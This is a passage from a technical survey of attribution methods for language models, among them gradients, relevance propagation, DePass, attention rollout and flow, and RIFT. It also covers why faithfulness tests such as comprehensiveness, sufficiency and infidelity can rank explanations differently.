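Despite the theorem, the scores still measure what they are defined to measure. For a model with one input, the Integrated Gradients score is exactly the effect on the output of moving from the baseline to the input, for both $f$ and $g$. The theorem does not cover feature ablation, because ablation scores need not sum to the total change in output.

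The plain gradient is not complete either, and it does distinguish $f$ from $g$, but it does not reliably predict the effect of larger changes. The gradient of $g$ is −1, which suggests that reducing $x$ would raise the output. Reducing $x$ to 0.75 does raise it to 1.125, but removing $x$ altogether lowers it to 0. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, which does not reveal that the output ever depends on $x$. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proposes a general criterion for such cases: an explanation is informative only if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave. Gradients fail this criterion for functions made of flat steps, because they are zero on every step, whatever its height.

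A separate theorem concerns feature rankings, which explanation templates depend on. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, such as a city and its postcode. Two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking must then put the city first for one model and the postcode first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking in this situation can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes them stable but leaves the city and the postcode tied. Few people can train a large language model many times, so this remedy is mostly practical for smaller models.

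### Passing relevance back through the layers

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do poorly on large language models even in tests that simply remove high-scoring tokens. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, blame noise, because gradients become erratic as they pass through many layers. Their method belongs to a family called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output and hands it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share, or relevance, among the neurons that fed it:

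$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight with which it feeds neuron $j$, and $z_j$ is the total that $j$ receives. If a neuron receives 2 × 3 = 6 from one input and 4 × 1 = 4 from another, and its relevance is 5, the two inputs get 3 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a rule called conservation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that a neuron that only transforms a single number passes its relevance on unchanged.

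Language models also contain steps that this formula does not fit, and Achtibat and colleagues worked out rules for them. One step rescales the numbers in each layer. A straightforward approximation of it would lose 99% of the relevance, so they treat the scale as a constant. Attention multiplies each token's content by an attention weight, and their rule gives half the relevance to each factor. The softmax function, which turns raw scores into attention weights, produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They therefore let some relevance be lost at this step, so conservation no longer holds exactly.

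They tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They replaced tokens one after another, first from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. Random scores should get about 0. On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, Integrated Gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. On predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, the same methods scored 10.93, 4.05 and 0.18. The next-best method on Wikipedia, which combined gradients with attention weights, scored 9.79. On questions about a passage, with the model Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP gave its highest score to a token inside the correct answer 96% of the time, but this tests plausibility, since the model may have used other parts of the passage.

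Relevance rules can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in earlier versions of the rules. For example, a network might multiply three inputs of 2 to get 8. Under the half-and-half rule, the inputs receive 2, 2 and 4 if the network multiplies the first two first, but 4, 2 and 2 if it starts with the last two. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing methods of this kind ignore the part of the model that encodes word order, which also violates conservation.

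### Decomposing the model's calculation

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) works forwards instead. It splits the model's internal state into one component per prompt token and carries the components through the layers separately, holding the attention weights and the neurons' activity at their original values. It divides what each neuron adds to the state among the components according to how strongly each one matches the neuron. At the end, the components' contributions sum exactly to the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In one example, where the model completes "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", "capital" gets 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14.

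The sum would be exact for any way of dividing a neuron's output into shares that add up to the whole, so only a test on altered prompts can show whether these particular shares are good. Hong and colleagues ran such a test with Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) on two sets of short prompts. Masking the tokens that this method scored highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those that gradient and attention methods scored highest. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the methods performed about equally.

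They also tested DePass on six models by putting a false statement before a factual question. They used it to trace signs of untruthfulness inside the model back to prompt tokens, then masked the 30% of tokens most responsible. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 61% correctly without the false statement, 3% with it, and 59% after the masking, compared with 16% after an earlier masking method. DePass did better than that method in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It did worse with both Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

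Because DePass holds the attention weights fixed, a word gets no credit for steering the model's attention towards other words. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) try to include that effect in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They start from the direction in the model's internal space that raises the answer's logit and carry it backwards through the layers, along paths for each token's content and paths for the control of attention, weighting the two equally. A token's score is the product of its embedding and the direction that arrives at its position. Gradient times input has the same form, with the plain gradient as the direction.

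The next table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. They zeroed the embeddings of some tokens and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability remained. Each figure is the amount left when they kept the highest-scoring tokens minus the amount left when they removed those tokens, summed over different numbers of tokens.

| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
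|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Target propagation clearly leads on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, and DePass does worse there than random scores. On questions about a passage, averaging the attention weights, a much simpler method, comes within three points of the best result. Target propagation is also faster than DePass, taking 129 seconds on the passages where DePass took 5,452.

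However, it does not satisfy completeness. Across 200 factual statements, the normalised gap between the sum of its scores and the answer's logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. Jantsch and colleagues also note that a score for the answer's logit misses words that make the answer more likely by lowering the logits of competing answers.

### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed for models that write from left to right, uses gradients only inside the attention layers. In each layer, token $i$ has a list of values $v_{i,c}$ that it offers to later positions and a weight $\lambda_i$ for how well it matches what the current position is looking for. The score is

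$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{i,c}\Bigr),$$

where $w_c$ is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to number $c$ in the attention layer's output. A token scores highly if the model attends to it and if what it supplies pushes towards the chosen word. The program then combines the scores from several layers. The maximum with zero discards evidence against the word, so a template that drew on these scores could never report what counted against an answer.

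Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with seven other methods and random scores on five datasets, using Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Grad-ELLM had the best average for both models on a measure of how much the output changes when high-scoring tokens tend to be removed. It led DeepLIFT, an older method related to gradients, by 0.919 to 0.887 for one model and 0.520 to 0.517 for the other. The larger lead depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and raw attention weights average 0.57. No method clearly won on a measure of how well the high-scoring tokens preserve the output by themselves, and Grad-ELLM scored below gradient times input for both models.

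These tests all measure what happens when tokens are removed or lose their content. They don't test whether a score predicts the effect of a small change in wording, which is closer to the kind of question the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues addresses.

All the methods in this section also need access to the model's internals. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients need embeddings and gradients, Grad-ELLM also needs the attention layers, and the propagation and decomposition methods need the weights and activations of every layer. Huang and Chan therefore limit their method to models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Mistral. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider's interface cannot compute any of these scores.

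## Attention weights tested against word replacement

Attention weights provide attribution scores with the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them while producing its answer. They can also work surprisingly well. On one task in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues, a plain average of the weights nearly matched the best method.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) describes every version of attention as giving each item a weight of zero or more, with the weights summing to 1, then multiplying each item's representation by its weight and adding up the results. If the weight on "Krusty" is 0.4, then 40% of the mixture comes from that token's position. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters repeats this in 28 layers of 24 attention heads, each with its own weights, so each token has 672 sets of weights.

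Attention weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of the credit for an output. Many researchers coloured the words of a text by attention weight and presented the result as an explanation.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks (an older kind of model that reads a text word by word) with one layer of attention on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither was reliably true. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3. In one negative review, the network gave "waste" a high weight, but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the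 prediction unchanged. A heat map of either set would have looked like an explanation.

They suspected that the layers below the attention layer caused the problem. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position before it computes attention, so a high weight on the position of "waste" does not necessarily mean that the word itself mattered. In a simpler network that did not mix the words, the weights agreed much better with gradients.

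Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens, so there are many ways to adjust the weights while keeping a single output fixed. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

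To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. However, the new weights usually contained less useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating networks' weights. On two news tasks, the network did almost as well with equal weights on all words, so those tasks could not be used to test whether attention explains anything.

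Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers and took a middle position, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Removing items in order of attention usually changed the classifier's decision sooner than removing them at random, but in many cases following a gradient ranking changed it sooner still. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) then asked why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

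Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the question to small language models. They increased attention to tokens such as "the", "of" and commas by 16% to 24%, but the models' predictions did not improve overall. They checked the increase only at short distances, though, and the failures to improve occurred at longer ones.

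Most of these experiments changed the attention weights, but users of a language model change the words in its input. Even if attention weights don't fully explain the model's reasoning, they might still predict how changing those words affects the output.

### Rollout and attention flow

A weight in layer 20 does not refer to a word in any simple sense. By then, the representation at "Krab" contains information from every earlier token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both use a graph with one node for each token after each layer, and links from every layer to the next. A token also keeps part of its own representation, because each layer adds its result to what was already there. This is called the residual connection, and Abnar and Zuidema give it the same weight as attention. The link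 from token $j$ to token $i$ in layer $\ell$ has the weight

$$c_\ell(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar{A}^{\ell}_{ij} + \delta_{ij}\bigr),$$

where $\bar{A}^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention that $i$ pays to $j$, averaged over the heads, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output and adds up the products. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the input token to the output.

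For example, suppose a model has two layers and its prompt has three tokens. We want to score the first token's influence on the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens in this model cannot attend to later ones, so its link to itself is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The other weights are invented.

| Route from the first token | Link in layer 1 | Link in layer 2 | Product | Narrowest link |
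|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in place, then moves to the last position | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moves to the middle token, then to the last position | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Moves to the last position, then stays there | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Rollout gives the first token 0.31. Attention flow gives it 0.45, since the three routes share no links and can all carry their maximum at once.

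Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a small model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, after words such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token with a placeholder and recorded how the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with attention flow, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights in the last layer. Every token in this model could attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens of the text in a model that reads from left to right, and advised users to correct for this.

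Uncorrected rollout has since done badly on language models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, measured how well different scores pick out the answer in a passage. Rollout got 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores, while their own method, which uses the strongest attention link in each layer, got 0.601. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, put an irrelevant story excerpt before the passage containing the answer. On all four models, rollout ranked last of ten methods and assigned more of its total score to the excerpt than to the passage.

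### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues use the same graph but score each token by its single best route. They call the method RIFT, for Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers, and borrow the idea from electrical circuits. The resistance of a link is 1 divided by its weight, so a link of 0.25 has a resistance of 4 and a link of 0.01 has a resistance of 100. Resistances along a route add up, and a token's score is the inverse of the smallest total:

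$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Bigl(\min_{\text{routes from } s} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The three routes in the table have resistances of 1 + 4 = 5, 5 + 6.7 = 11.7 and 20 + 1.7 = 21.7. The first token therefore scores 1/5 = 0.2, and the two routes with higher resistance add nothing to this score.

Listing every route is impossible in a real model. With 28 layers, there are about $3 \times 10^{27}$ routes from a token 100 places before the end of the prompt. RIFT finds the best one by working backwards. Let $B_\ell(i)$ be the smallest resistance from token $i$ after layer $\ell$ to the final position after the last layer. After the last layer, this is 0 for the final position and infinite for every other. Each earlier layer follows from

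$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\Bigl[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\Bigr].$$

In the example, the first backward step gives the three tokens resistances of 4, 6.7 and 1.7. For the first token, the second step compares 1 + 4, 5 + 6.7 and 20 + 1.7, and keeps the smallest sum, 5. The other tokens reuse the same resistances from the first step, so one sweep through the layers scores the whole prompt. The sweep took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. Replacing every token in turn on a graphics card took 4.4 seconds per prompt with one model and 11.4 seconds with another.

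Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 per layer to a route's total, while moving to another token adds 2 divided by the attention weight. The best route has the lowest total, so it tends to stay at the final position until a layer where that position attends strongly to the token, then move there directly. In the study, 94% to 100% of the best routes to the token that held the answer consisted of one such jump. In the Qwen3 models, 87% of the jumps on synthetic prompts happened at the same layer, such as layer 20 of 28. This may be where the model reads the answer from the prompt, but nobody has tested that by intervening on the layer.

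### Why early tokens score highly

An early token has more routes to the end of the prompt than a late one, and rollout and attention flow add up all these routes. Jin and colleagues show the effect by making every link equally strong, so that no token has a real advantage. The next table gives the scores for a two-layer model with every link set to 0.5.

| | Previous token | Token ten places back |
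|---|---|---|
| Number of routes | 2 | 11 |
| Attention rollout | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Attention flow | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| RIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With two layers, a token $d$ places back has $d + 1$ routes. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to rollout and 0.5 to attention flow. Every route has a resistance of 2 + 2 = 4, so RIFT is always ¼. With more layers, attention flow still grows in proportion to distance, but rollout grows much faster.

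Real attention weights cannot all be 0.5, since the links into a token must sum to 1, but attention flow has a similar problem with them. Flow from a token can reach the final position only through that token's own position or a later one, so the last layer's links from those positions limit it. This limit is never higher for a later token than for an earlier one. For one of the Qwen3 models, attention flow equalled the limit exactly, so it ranked the tokens from first to last regardless of their content. It did the same in 383 of the 384 held-out prompts for the Qwen3 models. Rollout scores also followed position closely, with correlations of −0.54 to −0.91 with a token's closeness to the end.

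Higher scores for early tokens are not always an error, because language models rely more on some positions than others. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured each position's influence with gradients averaged over many texts. They often found a U-shape, with the most influence at the beginning and end. They attribute the influence of early tokens to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones, and that of recent tokens largely to residual connections. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) notes that an earlier theory without residual connections predicted that the first token would end up with all the influence.

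Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection is a poor approximation. When Herasimchyk and colleagues instead used the split measured in each layer, the average distance between rollout's position profile and the measured profile fell from 0.60 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction makes rollout accurate about the average importance of a given position, such as the tenth, but does not show which word mattered in a particular prompt.

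### The replacement experiment

Jin and colleagues first expected a different score, effective resistance, to work. It lets current spread over all routes, as in a real circuit. In an exploratory round, this score was almost unrelated to the effects of replacing tokens, and the path of least resistance did far better. Because they had chosen RIFT after seeing these results, they needed new data to test it fairly.

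They fixed the code, sample sizes and decision rule before measuring any effects on the new prompts. RIFT had to beat rollout, attention flow and token distance (a score that ranks the closest tokens highest) in every set of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. They repeated the procedure for a second family of models and for natural text, which made nine sets of 64 prompts, or 576 prompts. The models were three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

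Seven of the nine sets used artificial lookup tasks. A prompt listed records such as "river: M" among filler sentences, and the model had to give the letter paired with one key. In a two-step version, the key led to a word and the word to a letter. In another version, each key appeared twice with different letters, and the model had to give the first. The other two sets used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. The model had to copy a one-word answer from the paragraph.

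In each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens twice each. These included tokens that led to the answer, some from competing records or sentences, and some filler. For the lookup tasks, they measured the change in the gap between the logits of the correct letter and a letter that was never a value in the prompt. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They defined each token's causal influence as the average absolute change over its two replacements, and tested how well the scores predicted it.

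The next table shows the average rank correlation between each score and this measured influence.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Token distance | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

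Across the nine sets, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. RIFT had the higher correlation in all 27 planned comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.88. The comparisons overlap, however. For the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranks tokens from first to last and token distance ranks them from last to first, so the two baselines give nearly opposite rankings. Token distance did well only on the two-step task, where the relevant records came right before the question.

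### Noise in the measured effects

The rankings from the two random replacements had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.71 with each other, so even a perfect score would not reach a correlation of 1 in this experiment. RIFT predicted the ranking from a single replacement with a correlation of 0.48 to 0.63, which is 77% to 96% of the correlation between the two replacements.

That makes RIFT nearly as good as one more replacement, but one replacement is a rough measurement. Jin and colleagues estimate that an ideal score could reach about 0.86 to 0.91 against the average of two replacements, well above RIFT's best result.

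### What RIFT detects

Much of RIFT's success comes from separating the tokens that lead to the answer from the rest. In the lookup tasks, it ranked a relevant token above an irrelevant one 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% for rollout. But a rule that marked the relevant records and treated all other tokens alike would have reached correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63 on the same prompts. Nobody could use this rule on an ordinary prompt, because it requires knowing the relevant records in advance. Still, its result shows that a high correlation here requires little knowledge of finer differences between tokens. Among tokens outside those records, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, partly because their effects were small and noisy.

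The results on natural text are more convincing. For a SQuAD question about what type of animal onlookers thought was piloting a boat, RIFT correctly ranked "monkey" first and also identified the word with the second-largest effect. It ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 SQuAD prompts. Its correlations were 0.68 and 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.60 for a rule that marked the answer and the nearby words from the question.

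RIFT scores are always positive, so they cannot distinguish a word that supported the answer from one that counted against it. When Jin and colleagues kept the signs of the measured changes, RIFT's correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.47, though it was still higher than those of the three baselines. A template that printed "the model answered M because of" followed by the highest-scoring token would imply that the token supported M, which the score cannot show.

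Some simpler attention scores came close to RIFT. The widest path scores each route by its lowest-weight link and gives the token the score of its best route, which is 0.25 in the three-token example. This method tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets and trailed it by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others. The largest attention weight from the final position to a token in any layer trailed RIFT by 0.03 to 0.20. Attention weights therefore help predict the effect of replacing words, at least in these tasks, and rollout and attention flow fail largely because of how they combine the weights.

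### Limits of the comparison

Jin and colleagues chose baselines that, like RIFT, need only the run that produced the answer. They also tried gradient times input on the lookup tasks as a diagnostic outside the decision rule, and its correlation was only 0.18 to 0.33. It is a weak method to compare against, since it also did badly in the tests by Achtibat and colleagues. The study did not compare RIFT with Integrated Gradients, AttnLRP, or versions of rollout and attention flow that correct for position.

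Replacing "M" with another letter tests whether the model uses that particular letter. Deleting the record, masking the letter, or removing many tokens at once could produce a different ranking. On two other, gradient-based measures of influence, RIFT still led in most of the lookup sets, but rollout matched or beat it for two of the Qwen3 models.

The tests used prompts of at most 307 tokens, single-token answers, and models with up to 4 billion parameters. For SQuAD, Jin and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so the natural-text results do not show whether RIFT can find the words that led to a mistake, which is often what a developer needs. RIFT also requires the attention weights of every layer, which the fast attention software used in many systems does not return.

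*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a competing method, AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head. Training took the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the model, spread over 2,000 example texts with random parts removed. After that, scoring a new text took less than half the time of one ordinary run. The learned scores predicted the effects of removing text about as well as a linear method, similar to LIME, that tests many altered versions of every prompt. Plain averages of attention did much worse on some models.

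The heads differ greatly in how useful they are. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to the three distances the model mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. RIFT averages all the heads in a layer before searching for a route, so it may lose some of this information. Jin and colleagues left AT2 out of their comparison because it needs training. No one has tested whether learned weights for the heads would improve RIFT.

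## When tests of faithfulness disagree

Most comparisons of attribution methods either remove the high-scoring tokens or keep only those tokens, and this choice can change which method performs best. Hong and colleagues found that their method, DePass, beat gradient and attention methods when they masked the highest-scoring tokens, but not when they kept only those tokens. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and considers how an evaluator should choose among the tests.

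### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two of the tests for a benchmark of seven text datasets. Both apply to a set of selected words $R$, such as the words that fill the gaps in an explanation template. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it receives the full input $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R),$$

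where $x \setminus R$ is the input without the selected words and $p(R)$ is the probability given the selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the evaluator deletes the selected words, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator deletes everything else, so, confusingly, a lower value is better.

Suppose an input consists of the words A, B and C, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 given all three words, 0.8 given A alone, 0.3 given C alone, 0.6 given A and B, and 0.8 given B and C. Suppose also that one explanation selects A and another selects C.

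| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Word A scores higher on sufficiency, and word C scores higher on comprehensiveness. A alone is nearly enough to reproduce the model's prediction, but removing it changes the prediction little. Removing C has a larger effect, although C alone gives the prediction little support. Either word could therefore complete the template "The model mainly relies on ___", depending on which test is used.

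Such reversals also occur with real models. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weights, by gradients and by LIME, and averaged each test over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097, where lower is better). Gradients and attention ranked in opposite orders on the two tests for five of the seven datasets. However, LIME came first on both tests on six datasets, so the choice of test does not always matter.

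Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the scores themselves:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \bigl[f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of word $i$, and $I$ is a random alteration. For deletions, $I_i$ is 1 for each deleted word and 0 for the others. The sum is the change the scores predict, and the inner bracket is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

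The infidelity test can rank words differently depending on which alterations the evaluator uses. If she deletes one word at a time from ABC, the scores with zero infidelity are 0.1 for A and 0.3 for C, so C ranks above A. If she deletes two at a time, the scores of A and B must sum to 0.6 and those of B and C to 0.1, so A must score 0.5 more than C.

Yeh and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. The gradient has the lowest infidelity when inputs are changed one at a time by very small amounts, feature ablation when features are removed one at a time, and Shapley values when random sets of features are removed with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. The evaluator's choice of alterations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

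In the three-word example, adding B to A lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, but the tests can also disagree about models whose output never falls when a feature is added. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. They compare three sets of attribution scores, and select the top two features from each set for the tests that need a selection.

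| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores does best on one test. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 have an infidelity of 0 because they exactly match the falls in output when the evaluator removes each feature separately. Yet features 1 and 2 are the worst pair on both other tests, and by themselves give an output of only 1. A template with two gaps could turn these perfectly accurate scores into the worst of the three possible sentences, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

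### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues describe a test by three choices. The evaluator decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution from which the comparisons $\omega$ come, $\ell$ is the rule for assessing the model's response, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule for combining the assessments. They rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

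| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random alterations of a chosen kind | The output changes by the amount the scores predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced, all of one size | The output changes more when the replaced features have higher scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected words deleted | The output falls | One comparison |
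| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top features altered | The output falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top features altered slightly | The output changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the selected words deleted | The output stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored to a blurred image | The output is high | Average |
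| Prediction gap on unimportant features | All but the top features altered slightly | The output stays the same | Average |

Small differences in this table can change a verdict. Doubling every attribution score has no effect on faithfulness correlation, but it worsens infidelity if the scores were accurate before. If an explanation names a word that counted against the answer, removing that word raises the output, which counts as a failure on comprehensiveness but as a success on the prediction gap for important features.

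### Incomplete definition or unreliable tests

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement with an incomplete definition. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of words does not state a claim. Selecting certain words could mean that they are enough for the model's answer, which sufficiency tests, or that the answer depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests. Whether an explanation is faithful has a definite answer only after someone has settled what it claims, which alternative inputs the claim covers and how strictly it must hold. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete" in 2021.

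The tests could also disagree for two other reasons. Evaluators may define faithfulness differently. One might ask whether the model's internal computation uses the selected words, while another asks whether removing them lowers the output. Or the tests may measure the same quantity imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues reject the first reason because all eight tests judge explanations by the same standard, the model's outputs on original and altered inputs. They reject the second because the formulas define different quantities. The tests disagree even though the figures for A and C contain no error.

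The argument about measurement error is convincing, but the one about rival concepts is weaker. Their scheme allows only tests that compare outputs, so none of the eight could have tested the internal computation. They do limit their conclusion to measures for attribution scores and selected features.

If they are right, the evaluator should choose the test that fits the use. Someone who wants to cut a prompt down to a few words needs a sufficiency test, while someone who wants to know whether an answer depends on a person's name needs a comprehensiveness test. Knowing the use may not settle every question, as Shanklin and colleagues found when they examined a bank's procedure for explaining credit refusals. More specific templates would also help. An evaluator can check the claim "These words alone would have produced the same answer", but she has to guess which test to use for "the most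 important words".

Other researchers blame the tests. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tried these tests on decision trees, simple models whose workings are visible, so they could write perfect explanations. Even the best test was 30% off the correct value for these explanations. They conclude that current tests are not reliable enough for real use. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health and well-being, excludes tests that nobody has validated. None of the ten tests it analysed achieved perfect results.

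*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) offers a way to compare the tests, called diagnosticity. It is the probability that a test ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that test $F$ ranks $u$ higher. To calculate this, the evaluator needs pairs of explanations whose true order she already knows. She can pair a serious explanation with random scores, but a test that ranks that pair correctly may still not help her choose between two serious methods.

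Both views can be correct, because a test may measure its intended quantity badly and that quantity may also be wrong for the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues accept that tests can have errors, but point out that a more reliable test is not necessarily more appropriate. An evaluator could not decide between A and C through validation alone, however thorough.

Tests of explanations written in ordinary sentences also often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to such explanations for answers to commonsense questions. An explanation passed one test and failed the other in 48% of cases, averaged over four models.

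### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

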